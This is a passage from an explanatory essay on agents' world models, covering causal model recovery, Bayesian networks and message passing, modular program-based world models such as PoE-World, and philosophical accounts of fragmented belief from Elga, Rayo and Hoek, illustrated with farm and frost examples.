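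They tested the method on agents that had learned from 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Using 100 tries, they could certify only 7.3% of transitions at a failure rate of 0.01, and 40.2% at a failure rate of 0.15. They then placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a maze with 625 states, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent often got stuck in loops. This is only one comparison, but it illustrates how an agent with a mostly unreliable model can succeed if the model is accurate at the few steps the task depends on.

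### Adapting to changes in the environment

In all these tests, the agent gets new goals but the environment stays the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent has to know if the environment can change too.

A farmer who has noticed that low thermometer readings and frost go together can use the readings to predict frost, without knowing which causes which. Suppose the farmer knows that a neighbour has put the thermometer in a freezer. A farmer who understands that cold weather causes low readings will ignore the thermometer, but one who knows only that low readings and frost go together may cover the crop unnecessarily.

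The neighbour's action is an *intervention*, a change that sets or shifts a variable regardless of what normally determines it. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every intervention in a large class, one can recover a causal model from its decisions. The model shows which of the variables that affect the agent's utility influence which others, and with what probabilities.

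Their proof also relies on finding the point where a choice switches. Suppose a farmer who can't see the sky should cover the crop when the probability of frost is above 0.2, and a machine produces a frost with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the farmer starts covering the crop when *q* reaches 0.1, the natural probability of frost, *x*, must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9*x* = 0.2, so it is about 0.11. We can then repeat the test with the thermometer's needle stuck at freezing. If the farmer still switches at 0.1, the reading has no effect on frost. If low readings caused frost, the farmer would switch at a lower *q*.

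If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. The frost decision qualifies, but ordering water to refill a tank doesn't.
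- The agent must respond well to interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and it must know which intervention has taken place.
- The theorem excludes some finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but never its average. Such a variable has no effect on which decision has the highest expected utility, so the agent's decisions can't reveal it.

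Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. In an unchanging environment, a robot can achieve any goal as well as possible if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each combination of reading and weather. Those probabilities would be the same whether the cold caused the reading or the reading caused the cold. The robot therefore needs to know the effects of its own actions, but not the direction of cause and effect between things that happen at the same time.

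An agent also doesn't need to know what would have happened if it had acted differently, according to Nayebi. Suppose two pumps each start with probability 0.7, and a robot tries the left one, which starts. If dampness stops both pumps at the same times, the right one would certainly have started too. If the pumps tend to fail at different times, the probability that the right one would have started could be as low as 0.57. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

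### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues show that anyone who knew all of an agent's choices could use them to calculate the approximate transition probabilities. They add that this doesn't prove that the agent uses a model to plan. A robot that had memorised which button to press for each *k* would pass the pump test without considering how reliable the pump is. Zhu uses "model" in a similarly broad sense when observing that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

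Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so memorising the right choice for every goal would be impossible in practice. An agent with very general abilities therefore probably works out its choices instead. But the tests for a single transition use only a few goals, and an agent could memorise the right choices for those.

Even this limited sense of "model" is more demanding than the good regulator theorem's, which a regulator can satisfy by always responding the same way. Here, a robot that always pressed the green button would almost certainly fail whenever the pump was nearly certain to start more than *k* times.

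The recovered probabilities are approximately true because the theorem assumes that the agent actually succeeds at its goals. Savage's method doesn't assume this, so the beliefs it infers from an agent's preferences may be false. Richens and colleagues note that their method can also be used to infer beliefs without assuming success. If we assume only that the robot chooses well according to its own model of the farm, the point where it switches buttons shows how reliable it believes the pump is.

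An agent's world model may also be more accurate than its choices reveal. If the agent has an accurate model but makes mistakes in planning, its failure rate may be too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. When the agent is a neural network, researchers can sometimes find the model by examining the network's internal activity. This requires access to the network's internals, and it can be unclear whether the model they find was in the network or came from the tool they used to look for it.

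## Modular models and local updating

A world model that lists every state separately becomes unmanageable as variables are added. A farm described by 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether there is frost and whether the pump works, has 2³⁰ possible states. A table of each state's probability tonight would need over a billion entries, and every extra variable would double that number.

But most of these variables have little to do with each other. If each one depends directly on at most three others, its table needs at most 2³ = 8 probabilities, one for each combination of those three variables' values. The model of the whole farm then needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 probabilities, and each extra variable adds at most eight. The world model becomes a set of *modules*, parts that interact with the rest through few variables, and the agent can update or consult each module largely independently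 of the others.

### Bayesian networks

The standard way to write down such a model is a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram in which arrows point to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Following the arrows from a variable must never lead back to it.

For example, frost can freeze the pump that fills a drinking trough, and it can also damage the crop. Arrows run from frost to the pump, from the pump to the trough, and from frost to the crop.

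| Variable | Parent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | None | 0.2 |
| Frozen pump | Frost | 0.75 with frost, 0 without |
| Dry trough | Pump | 1 if the pump froze, 0.2 if it didn't |
| Damaged crop | Frost | 0.9 with frost, 0.1 without |

We get the probability of a complete world by multiplying one number from each table. A night with frost, a frozen pump, a dry trough and an undamaged crop has probability 0.2 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.015. The network has seven numbers, while a single table of all the worlds would have 16.

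The saving comes from the arrows that are missing. There is none between the trough and the crop, although a dry trough does make damage more likely, since both can result from frost. But once the farmer knows whether there was frost, the trough provides no further information about the crop:

P(damage given frost and a dry trough) = P(damage given frost)

The same is true on nights without frost. The trough and the crop are therefore *conditionally independent* given frost.

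### Updating by passing messages

Suppose the farmer wakes up and finds the trough dry. *Message passing* updates the network one link at a time:

1. From the trough to the pump. A dry trough has a probability of 1 if the pump froze and 0.2 if it didn't. These two numbers are the first message.
2. From the pump to frost. With frost, the pump may or may not have frozen, so the probability of a dry trough is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Without frost it is 0.2.
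3. At frost, the farmer combines this message with the original probabilities. Frost gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and no frost gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These are equal, so the probability of frost rises from 0.2 to 0.5.
4. From frost to the crop. The probability of damage is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Before, it was 0.26.

Going through all 16 worlds would give the same answers, but no step here involves more than two variables. The last step is Jeffrey conditioning, and the missing arrow between the trough and the crop guarantees the rigidity it requires.

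### How far an observation reaches

News usually has less effect on distant parts of a model. Suppose each variable in a chain copies the one before it 80% of the time and takes the opposite value 20% of the time. The second variable is "yes" with probability 0.8 if the first is "yes", and 0.2 if the first is "no". The first variable's influence on the second, measured by this difference, is 0.6. Each further link multiplies the influence by 0.6 again:

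| Links | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

Learning the first variable can therefore change the probability of the sixth by at most 0.08. Suppose the sixth is frost, and covering the crop is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above 0.2. If the farmer currently puts that probability at 0.3, learning the first variable can't lower it below 0.22, so the farmer can ignore that variable without working out its exact effect. If the farmer puts it at 0.25, the 0.08 limit doesn't rule out a drop below 0.2, so the farmer would have to finish the calculation.

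Influence doesn't always fade like this. If each variable in a chain exactly copies the one before it, the influence passes along at full strength, which is how a fault at a power station can stop a pump many miles away. One variable can also affect another by several routes, and the effects of those routes may add up.

### Relearning only what has changed

The arrows in the farmer's network run from cause to effect, so each table describes one mechanism, such as how the pump responds to cold. If the farmer insulates the pump so that frost freezes it only 10% of the time, the farmer has to change just one number in the network, from 0.75 to 0.1. When the farmer repeats the message passing, a dry trough raises the probability of frost from 0.2 to only 0.26, so it is much weaker evidence of frost than before.

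If the pump were insulated, a farmer who had learned only that half of all dry troughs follow a frost would have to observe many more nights to find the new figure. Reversing the causal model's arrows, so that they run from the trough to the pump to frost, would have represented the original probabilities equally well, but insulating the pump would then change the tables for all three variables. When one mechanism changes, an agent with a causal model has to relearn only the part that describes that mechanism. This advantage is known as *causal modularity*.

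Causal modularity also helps in unfamiliar situations. *AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on how well world models generalise, describes a favourable case in which each mechanism depends on only a few variables. An agent that has learned the mechanisms correctly can then predict what will happen in new combinations of circumstances, as long as each mechanism operates under familiar conditions. The paper also notes that a model can fit past data without having learned the right mechanisms. If every frost so far has come on a still night, the farmer's records can't show whether the pump would also freeze during a windy frost.

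Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested this kind of partial relearning on simulated robots in *BRICKS-WM* (2026). Their world model has one module for the robot's body and another for its surroundings, and the body can affect the surroundings only through a few numbers. After training the model on one task, they froze the core of the surroundings module and relearned the robot's side for a new task.

Freezing a module saves effort only if that part of the world has stayed the same. When a robot trained to walk had to run, this method scored 746 after 500,000 steps, compared with 636 and 662 for two leading systems that learned to run from scratch. Transfers between different bodies had mixed results. On a hopping robot, the module from the walking task scored 321 and the module from the running task scored 97, while the systems that started from scratch scored 281 and 194.

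### Wentworth and Lorell's Bayesian agent

In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell describe an agent that would behave in much the same way as the Bayesian agent people often imagine, but with far less computation. The agent people imagine lists every possible world, updates the probability of each one after every observation, and calculates the utility of every act in every world.

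An agent's modular world model is like a computer program made of small causal models that can call each other. A farmer with forty fields needs only one model of how a field drains, and can reuse it with each field's slope and soil. A model can also call itself. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a model that calculates the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, the factorial of 3 as 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on. A few lines of code can represent an infinite diagram this way, so an agent can model a world much bigger than its memory if the world is repetitive enough.

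Much of the model consists of *latent variables*, which the agent infers rather than observes. For example, people notice that things with bark also tend to have leaves, wood and roots, and they explain this by saying that these things are trees. Latent variables can make a model much smaller. A table that gives a probability for every combination of ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 entries. If the features are independent given whether something is a tree, 21 numbers are enough: one for the probability that it is a tree, and two for each feature.

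Two agents can use different latent variables and still make the same predictions. One might explain a loaded die's rolls by an unknown bias, while another records complicated correlations among the rolls. A latent variable may also correspond to nothing real, as when people believe in spirits. But agents usually care more about latent variables than about what they observe. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of wanting your spouse to be happy, not just to look happy.

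The agent also never has to calculate the total expected utility of an act. Suppose someone choosing between lamb karahi and a sisig burrito for lunch also cares about their father's collection of old milk bottles and about the tiny genetically engineered dragons that may exist one day. Lunch affects neither, so the bottles and the dragons contribute the same utility to both options and cancel out. The agent only has to follow the effects of the choice through its model until the differences between the options become negligible.

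The same principle lets an agent merge worlds with equal payoff differences. It works best when total utility is the sum of the utilities of different things. It works less well for a farmer close to bankruptcy, who would also have to consult the parts of the model about savings and debts.

Finally, the agent can store, or *cache*, results that it expects to need again. For example, the farmer with the sprinklers may remember that filling an empty tank is worth 20. If a new forecast then reduces the probability of frost from 0.4 to 0.05, filling it is worth only 2.5. A farmer who still relies on the stored 20 will pay 3 for a delivery of water, with a regret of 0.5.

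An agent can find such errors by checking a stored value against the probabilities and other values it should follow from. Correcting them may take a lot of thought, because most stored values depend on other stored values. Until the agent corrects them, it may act on contradictory beliefs, depending on which stored result it uses. A reader suggested that "amortised" was a better word than "cached", because an agent often stores a skill rather than a fact. With practice, it learns a quick response that replaces a slow calculation.

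### When the parts can't be kept separate

Observing a shared effect can make independent causes dependent. Suppose frost and power cuts occur independently, each with probability 0.1, and the pump stops if and only if at least one of them happens. The pump stops with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. If the farmer finds that it has stopped, the probability of frost rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that there was a power cut would then lower the probability of frost back to 0.1, while learning that there wasn't one would raise it to 1.

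This effect is called *explaining away*. The farmer could think about frost and the power supply separately until the pump stopped, but now has to consider them together. How far an agent can divide its model into separate parts therefore depends on what it has observed.

Even a small model can be hard to use. An exact message between two halves of a network needs only two numbers if they interact through one yes-or-no variable, but may need 2²⁰, or over a million, if they interact through 20. Passing messages one link at a time can also fail when there is more than one route between two variables, because evidence may travel around a loop and get counted twice, as when the farmer treated the second ring of a stuck alarm as new evidence of frost.

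Wong, Collins and colleagues point out in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) that exact probabilistic inference is intractable in general. Wentworth and Lorell expect that most updates in a realistic model won't have to propagate far, but they say that exactly which algorithm would work for a large, complicated model is an open problem.

### Does a capable agent need separate parts?

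The advantages of modules don't show that every capable agent has them. Nayebi proves a result about what he calls informational modularity, which applies his theorem about memory to tasks that fall into separate blocks, such as bets about water and bets about frost. Let *p* be a block's share of all the bets. Within that block, let *s* be the share of cases in which the agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least *m*. Then:

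*s* ≤ average regret × (1 + 2*m*)/(2*mp*)

Suppose the average regret is 0.01 and the right bets win with probability 0.8, so *m* is 0.3. If half the bets are about water, the agent can merge histories wrongly in at most about 5% of the water cases. If only 5% of the bets are about water, the limit is 53%, because an agent can do badly on a rare type of task without raising its average regret much. As the average regret approaches zero, the agent has to keep the distinctions that matter in every block.

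The agent can preserve these distinctions without storing them separately. Suppose a robot must remember whether the tank is full and whether the gate is locked. It could keep two notes, one for each fact, or a single label from 1 to 4 for the four combinations. Both memories preserve every distinction that the bets require, so both satisfy the corollary. But only the robot with two notes can update its belief about the tank without rewriting its belief about the gate. Nayebi suggests that modular specialisation should emerge in increasingly capable AI systems. That may be true, but the corollary doesn't show it, because it limits what a system can forget without constraining how the system organises its memory.

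Wentworth and Lorell's picture also separates an agent's world model from its goals and its method of choosing. Some critics doubt that people or language models work this way. For example, someone may resist a colleague's practical objections to their idea for a new tool because they are fond of the idea, so their values affect what they believe. People can separate their values from their beliefs with effort, but usually only for one question at a time. Out-of-date stored results could explain why a person's beliefs conflict, but not why those beliefs so often favour what the person wants.

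In a language model, a single neural network both represents the world and selects what to do, and training doesn't create a clear boundary between these functions. The network has no obvious component that someone could detach and connect to a different world model. The modular picture may therefore be more useful for designing agents than for describing existing ones.

### World models made of small programs

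Several recent AI systems build their world models from separate parts. One, *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), learns to predict Atari video games from a demonstration of less than a minute. A language model uses short extracts from the demonstration to write hundreds of small Python programs, each describing one rule of the game. One program might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another might predict how fast the player moves left on a platform.

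The system combines the programs' predictions by multiplying them, with a weight θ for each program:

P(outcome) is proportional to P₁(outcome)^θ₁ × P₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …

Suppose one program gives a 0.8 probability that the player moves left and 0.2 that the player stays still, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. If both have a weight of 1, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.32 for moving left and 0.12 for staying still, so the combined probability of moving left is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. If the second program has a weight of 0, the probability is 0.8. A program that makes no prediction about the player's movement gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't change the result. The system chooses the weights that best fit what it has observed, deletes programs with very low weights, and repeats the process as it plays.

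Each program takes the history of observations as input instead of a shared set of latent variables. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this design because adding a shared variable, such as how long the player has been falling, would change the input to every program. The system also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes.

PoE-World was tested on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game in which the player has to reach a key while avoiding skulls. For Montezuma's Revenge, an earlier system that wrote one program for the whole game produced fewer than 100 lines of code and predicted that the player could fly. PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines and was the only system tested that reached the key. It did so in five of nine attempts, and in four of nine on a rearranged version of the game for which it had seen no demonstration. In Pong, it did better than the other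 methods when data was scarce but still lost the game by about 12 points, whereas a standard learning algorithm won by 17 points after 20 million steps of training.

Without the constraints, PoE-World succeeded in only two of nine attempts at each version of Montezuma's Revenge, although it predicted the next frame almost as accurately as with them (30% correct instead of 31% on the original version). Nine attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that the constraints prevent errors that ruin long plans.

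*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) makes the updates more local. Its system, OneLife, gives each rule a condition for when it applies. If the player and a zombie both move, the system adjusts the weights of the rules about player and zombie movement, but not those about the player's inventory. OneLife learned from a single unguided episode of a survival game and modelled 16 of 23 game mechanics better than a strong baseline. *CASSANDRA* (2026) objects that PoE-World and OneLife can only handle outcomes that fall into separate categories, and have not been tested in complex environments where chance plays a large role.

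Splitting a model into many rules can also make it worse. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), Dong, Zheng and colleagues compared PoE-World with their own system, which writes one complete program for each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, their system correctly predicted the player's exact position eight frames after a chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. A single program can specify which rule takes priority when movement, collisions and falls interact at the same spot.

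The comparison favoured Mind-Studio in some ways. Mind-Studio's language model received a file describing the game, including the positions of the walls, while PoE-World was tested without its own planner, which was too slow to finish. In one of the other three games, PoE-World predicted better than Mind-Studio on random play.

### Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, because training changes connections that the old skills rely on. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes systems that avoid this by keeping a library of mechanisms and updating only the relevant part of it.

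Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, tested how much a modular design helps. They gave simulated robot arms six series of tasks, each ending with a task that combined the earlier ones, such as opening a drawer and putting a cube inside. Their modular world model added three new components for each task, froze the old ones, and learned how much weight to give each component. They compared it with a similar model that used a single network.

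| | Modular model | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting (lower is better) | 3.85 | 34.97 |
| Benefit from earlier tasks when learning the last one (higher is better) | 36.18 | 38.11 |

The modular model forgot far less than the single network, but it was no better at using what it had learned from earlier tasks to master the final one. Both models converted camera images into an internal description with a component that the researchers had already trained on demonstrations of every task and then frozen. A real robot wouldn't have such a component, and without it the modular model forgot as much as the single network, because its old components stayed fixed while the descriptions they received kept changing. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had avoided shared latent variables because of a similar problem.

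### Building a model for each question

Wong and colleagues propose that people often build a small model for the question at hand and reason within it. To test this, they built a system in which a language model reads a description of a situation, lists the variables that seem relevant and how they depend on each other, and writes a short program that represents them. A standard algorithm then runs the program many times and keeps only the runs that match the observations. The proportion of those runs in which an event happens estimates its probability.

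They compared the system with people who read about imaginary sports tournaments and judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win next. There were three experiments:

- In the first, 78 people read a detailed explanation of how factors such as strength and effort determined the results.
- In the second, 80 people read a brief description and had to fill in the rest themselves.
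- In the third, 20 people also read new details that other participants had made up, such as an athlete having an energy drink or pulling a muscle.

The system's judgments matched people's about as closely as two groups of people matched each other. They were generally closer to people's judgments than the same language model's direct answers, with or without written reasoning, though the biathlon showed little difference. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, where no model written in advance could have included all the new details.

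When a fast runner lost one race to a slower one, the language model on its own sometimes reversed its ranking of the two, despite all the other results. The small programs handled such upsets better because they could attribute the loss to a temporary lack of effort.

These experiments measured how closely the system resembled people, not whether its answers were correct. The system also had trouble inventing concepts that weren't in its examples. Until the researchers gave it an example of how to put events in order, it often failed to represent that an injury in one match would affect only later matches.

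## Beliefs stored as answers to separate questions

People often know something and fail to use it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". "Dreamt" does. Readers who get stuck already know how to spell this word, and they can use that knowledge to write it but not to find it from its ending.

Phone books have the same limitation. An ordinary one makes it easy to look up a person's number, but finding out whose number is 545-3899 could mean reading hundreds of pages. Computer hackers in the early 1980s therefore prized "reverse" phone books, which listed the same entries by number. So to predict what an agent will do, we need to know both what information is in its world model and which decisions the agent can use that information for.

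### Two maps of one town

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis might have behaved. If someone asked him which way was north, he would point across the street when he was on Nassau Street and along the track when he was on the train. In both places he would say that the street and the railway were parallel, and he would walk at right angles to one to reach the other.

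Egan argues that Lewis would act sensibly on one consistent map in the street and on a different consistent map on the train. He wouldn't act like someone with a single contradictory map, who thinks the town is geometrically impossible. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas, from which a person selects different maps for different purposes.

In standard decision theory, an agent uses the same probabilities for every choice, so it has only one map of the world. This leads to *logical omniscience*, which means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, including every truth of logic and mathematics. An agent believes *A* when *A* is true in every world it considers possible. If *B* is true wherever *A* is, then *B* is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent believes *B* too.

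Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give an example where assuming logical omniscience leads to bad advice. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the solution on a note within Watson's reach. Watson should obviously look at the note. But a logically omniscient agent would already be certain of the solution, so the note wouldn't be worth even the slight effort of looking.

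### Beliefs as answers

Yalcin and others avoid this result by treating each belief as an answer to a question. A *question*, in their sense, is a partition of the possible worlds. "What is the date?" divides them into one cell for each date, and an answer rules out some of the cells. A belief is a question paired with an answer, so two different beliefs can be true in exactly the same worlds. Someone may know the answer to "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" without having an answer to "Which words end in 'mt'?"

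Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, explains why a set of worlds isn't enough to represent a belief. Anyone who believes a conjunction, such as that tigers and zebras are striped, surely believes each part of it. But if beliefs were just sets of worlds, this principle would make everyone logically omniscient. Whenever *A* entails *B*, "*A*" is true in exactly the same worlds as "*A* and *B*", so anyone who believed *A* would also believe "*A* and *B*", and therefore *B*. The argument fails if beliefs include questions, because "*A*" and "*A* and *B*" may answer different questions.

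### From questions to actions

To turn this into a theory of choice, we need to know which of an agent's many answers it will act on. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, proposes that:

1. A choice *raises* a question if, within each of the question's cells, every option has a constant payoff.
2. The agent acts on its answer to that question. It avoids any option that is worse than some other option in every world that its answer leaves open.

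Marschak's method of merging worlds with identical payoff columns gives the coarsest question that a choice raises. The choice also raises every finer question, since splitting a group of merged worlds doesn't change their payoffs.

This forces some of an agent's beliefs to agree. Suppose a farmer's choice of seed depends only on the month. The choice raises the question "What month is it?" and also the finer question "What is the date?" If the farmer answered "August" to the first and "5 July" to the second, the two answers could require incompatible actions.

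Hoek calls one question a *part* of another if every complete answer to the second settles the first, as the date settles the month. He proves that an agent that acts on its answers in this way must have matching answers to a question and its parts. A farmer who believes the date is 5 July must also believe the month is July. Conversely, a farmer who has some view about the date and learns that the month is July must rule out every date in other months.

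But the agent doesn't have to believe everything that its beliefs entail. Hoek cites an experiment in which one group of students at the University of Arizona estimated the number of murders a year in Detroit, and another group estimated the number in Michigan. The median estimates were 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan, even though Detroit is in Michigan. In Hoek's theory, one person could give both answers, because neither question is part of the other.

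### A frozen field and a full pipe

The same thing can happen on a farm. One field is lower and colder than the rest, and only that field has a crop. A water pipe runs through all the fields and will burst if any of them freezes. The farmer has to decide whether to cover the crop and whether to drain the pipe.

| | Low field freezes | Only higher fields freeze | No field freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
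| Cover the crop | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Leave it uncovered | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Drain the pipe | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Leave the pipe full | −40 | −40 | 0 |

The payoffs for the crop are the same in the last two columns, so the choice about the crop depends only on the question "Will the low field freeze?" The payoffs for the pipe are the same in the first two columns, so the choice about the pipe depends only on the question "Will any field freeze?" Neither question is part of the other, because another field might freeze even if the low field doesn't, and knowing that some field will freeze doesn't settle whether the low one will.

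The farmer reads a thermometer and becomes convinced that the low field will freeze. Later, a neighbour says that the farm will escape the frost tonight, and the farmer believes it without thinking of the low field. The farmer then covers the crop, which is right, but leaves the pipe full. If the low field is certain to freeze, leaving the pipe full has a regret of 35, although the farmer already had the information needed to avoid it.

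No single set of probabilities could justify both choices. Covering the crop is worthwhile only if the probability that the low field freezes is above 0.2. Leaving the pipe full is worthwhile only if the probability that at least one field freezes is below 0.125. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the low field is one of the fields.

The farmer could also lose money to anyone who noticed the conflict. For example, the farmer might pay 9 for a ticket that pays 10 if the low field freezes, and another 9 for a ticket that pays 10 if no field freezes. At most one ticket can pay out, so the farmer will lose at least 8.

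The farmer can fix this by considering both questions together. The combined question has three cells, which are the columns of the table. The farmer's first belief rules out every column except the first, and the second belief rules out every column except the third, so the farmer has to give up one of the beliefs. If the farmer trusts the thermometer more than the neighbour, the farmer drains the pipe.

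This explains how reasoning can be useful even though it provides no new information about the world. By considering questions together, an agent can use what it already knows in more of its choices. An agent with a view on every possible question would be logically omniscient, and Hoek treats standard decision theory as this limiting case.

Hoek gives three reasons why people don't get that far. They may lack the concepts a question requires. King William III believed England could avoid war with France, but he had no view about nuclear war. The combined question may also have too many cells to consider. Or people may not realise which question to ask, as when the farmer doesn't think to ask about the low field and the pipe together.

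### How far news travels

In Hoek's theory, new evidence spreads from one question to another through the parts they share. If you learn that the capital of Turkey is Ankara rather than Istanbul, your list of European capitals and your list of Asian capitals both change, because both include Turkey's capital.

New information about one question can also change the answer to another that has nothing in common with it. Suppose a farmer believes that either there is frost and the pump has frozen, or neither has happened. The farmer also believes that either the pump has frozen and the drinking trough is dry, or neither has happened. On learning that there is frost, the farmer updates the first belief and concludes that the pump has frozen. The second belief also covers the pump, so the farmer updates it too and concludes that the trough is dry.

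This resembles message passing in a Bayesian network, but here an update can fail to spread even when the farmer has all the relevant information. If the farmer has never considered the pump and the trough together, they update their beliefs about the pump but not about the trough, and nobody takes water to the animals. Likewise, if you know that a meeting is at three and see that it is now two, Hoek's theory doesn't guarantee that you will realise you have an hour left. You will realise it automatically only if you already have a view connecting the two times with the length of the wait.

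### Access tables

Elga and Rayo organise an agent's information by situation instead of by question. Their *access table* lists types of situation, called choice conditions, and the information the agent can use in each. In one example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw someone fat and beardless.

| Choice condition | Information the witness can use |
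|---|---|
| Picking someone out of a line-up | The criminal was thin and bearded |
| Helping to draw a sketch | The criminal was fat and beardless |

A second witness might do the reverse. We could describe both witnesses as believing that the criminal had a beard and also believing that he didn't, so a list of beliefs can't distinguish them, but the access table can. The table also shows a risk in inferring an agent's world model from its choices, since someone who saw only a witness's line-up choices would be wrong about what that witness would tell the artist.

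The conditions may have to specify a kind of action as well as a kind of situation. Cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left. Competent cyclists use this fact whenever they turn, but most give the opposite instructions when they explain how to ride. In another example, from Egan, a chess player makes excellent moves while giving terrible advice to the people at the next board, so two maps can be in use at once.

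Elga and Rayo turn the access table into a *fragmented decision theory* by giving each row its own set of probabilities. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility under the probabilities in the row for its current condition. Standard decision theory is the special case where the table has only one row.

Elga and Rayo argue against representing an agent's beliefs as a single, inconsistent set of probabilities, because people aren't ignorant of all logic. Someone who understands the words shouldn't think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". But if a single set of probabilities respects every obvious step like this, it also respects every conclusion that the agent could reach through a chain of such steps, even if the conclusion isn't obvious. If *A* is no more probable than *B*, and *B* is no more probable than *C*, then *A* is no more probable than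 *C*, and the same is true of a chain with a thousand links.

An access table can make different pieces of logic available to an agent in different conditions. In each condition, the agent has to respect only the obvious connections among the sentences it is attending to. Each row of the table is perfectly consistent about the world itself, so Elga and Rayo represent ignorance of logic as ignorance about language, such as not knowing whether a complicated sentence is true.

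### Choosing what to think about

In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a long sentence is true. The sentence has three parts:

- It is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny.
- It is not both windy and sunny.
- It is sunny and windy, or it is windy.

The first part is true exactly when it is sunny, and the third exactly when it is windy. The second is true exactly when it isn't both sunny and windy, so the whole sentence is a contradiction and the bet always loses, but Watson can't see this at a glance.

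Elga and Rayo treat attending to one part of the sentence as an act that Watson can choose like any other. Suppose his current probabilities give the sentence a 0.1 chance of being true. Buying the bet at once has an expected gain of 0.1 × 100 − 5 = £5. If he expects a little thought to settle the matter, he can plan to buy the bet only if the sentence turns out to be true, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 95 = £9.50. Thinking is therefore worth up to £4.50 to him. He works through the parts, discovers the contradiction and keeps his £5. (Estimating the value of thinking also takes thought, and Elga and Rayo leave this problem open.)

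What Watson learns about the sentence changes every row of his table, so he can use it later for any purpose. In Hoek's model, by contrast, a discovery affects only the questions connected to it. Elga and Rayo call their model a toy model and say that a more general one would probably have to allow some rows to stay unchanged.

Another difficulty is how finely to divide the conditions. A table with a separate row for every situation could fit any behaviour and would explain none of it. Elga and Rayo recommend using enough rows to capture most of what the agent does, but few enough to reveal a pattern. Hoek objects that, on this account, the content of a belief doesn't tell us when the agent will act on it. "She thinks beans are healthy" is a good explanation of why someone eats beans every day only if people regularly act on such beliefs.

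### What a bank card shows about Hoek's theory

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *Idle Questions* that Hoek's rule about parts has an awkward consequence. In their example, Chip knows by heart that the security code on his bank card is 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is a prime number, so "Is the code prime?" is a part of that question. Hoek's theory therefore implies that Chip can't believe that the code is 107, as an answer to "What is the code?", without also believing that it is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime.

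They find a similar problem in one of Hoek's own examples. Juliet sees a smudged phone number on a note and recognises the last four digits, 6300, as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she dials the first six digits of his number but can't remember the rest. Hoek explains this by saying that the note and the phone booth raise different questions. But Juliet seems to have a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?", since she dials the first six digits. "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is part of that question, and she believes the answer is yes. By Hoek's rules, she should be able to put the two answers together and dial the whole number.

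Kipper and colleagues consider three replies:

- Perhaps Chip believes that his code is prime but doesn't know that the sentence "the code is prime" is true. A defender of the single map could say the same, however, and then there would be less need for questions. Chip might also be deciding whether to change to a prime code for extra security, and that choice depends on the number itself, not on a sentence.
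- Perhaps we should include impossible worlds, such as one where the code is 107 but 107 isn't prime. But then we would also have to include worlds where the date is 5 July and the month isn't July, so the month would no longer be part of the date.
- Perhaps Hoek could drop the rules about parts. But he derived them from his account of how beliefs guide action, so he would have to give that up too.

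The objection is convincing in Chip's case, because he would have to calculate whether 107 is prime. It doesn't apply to the farmer's mistake about the pipe, because neither of the farmer's questions is part of the other. Hoek's theory is therefore better at explaining why people fail to connect two questions than why they fail to work out an answer.

### Does fragmentation explain failures of deduction?

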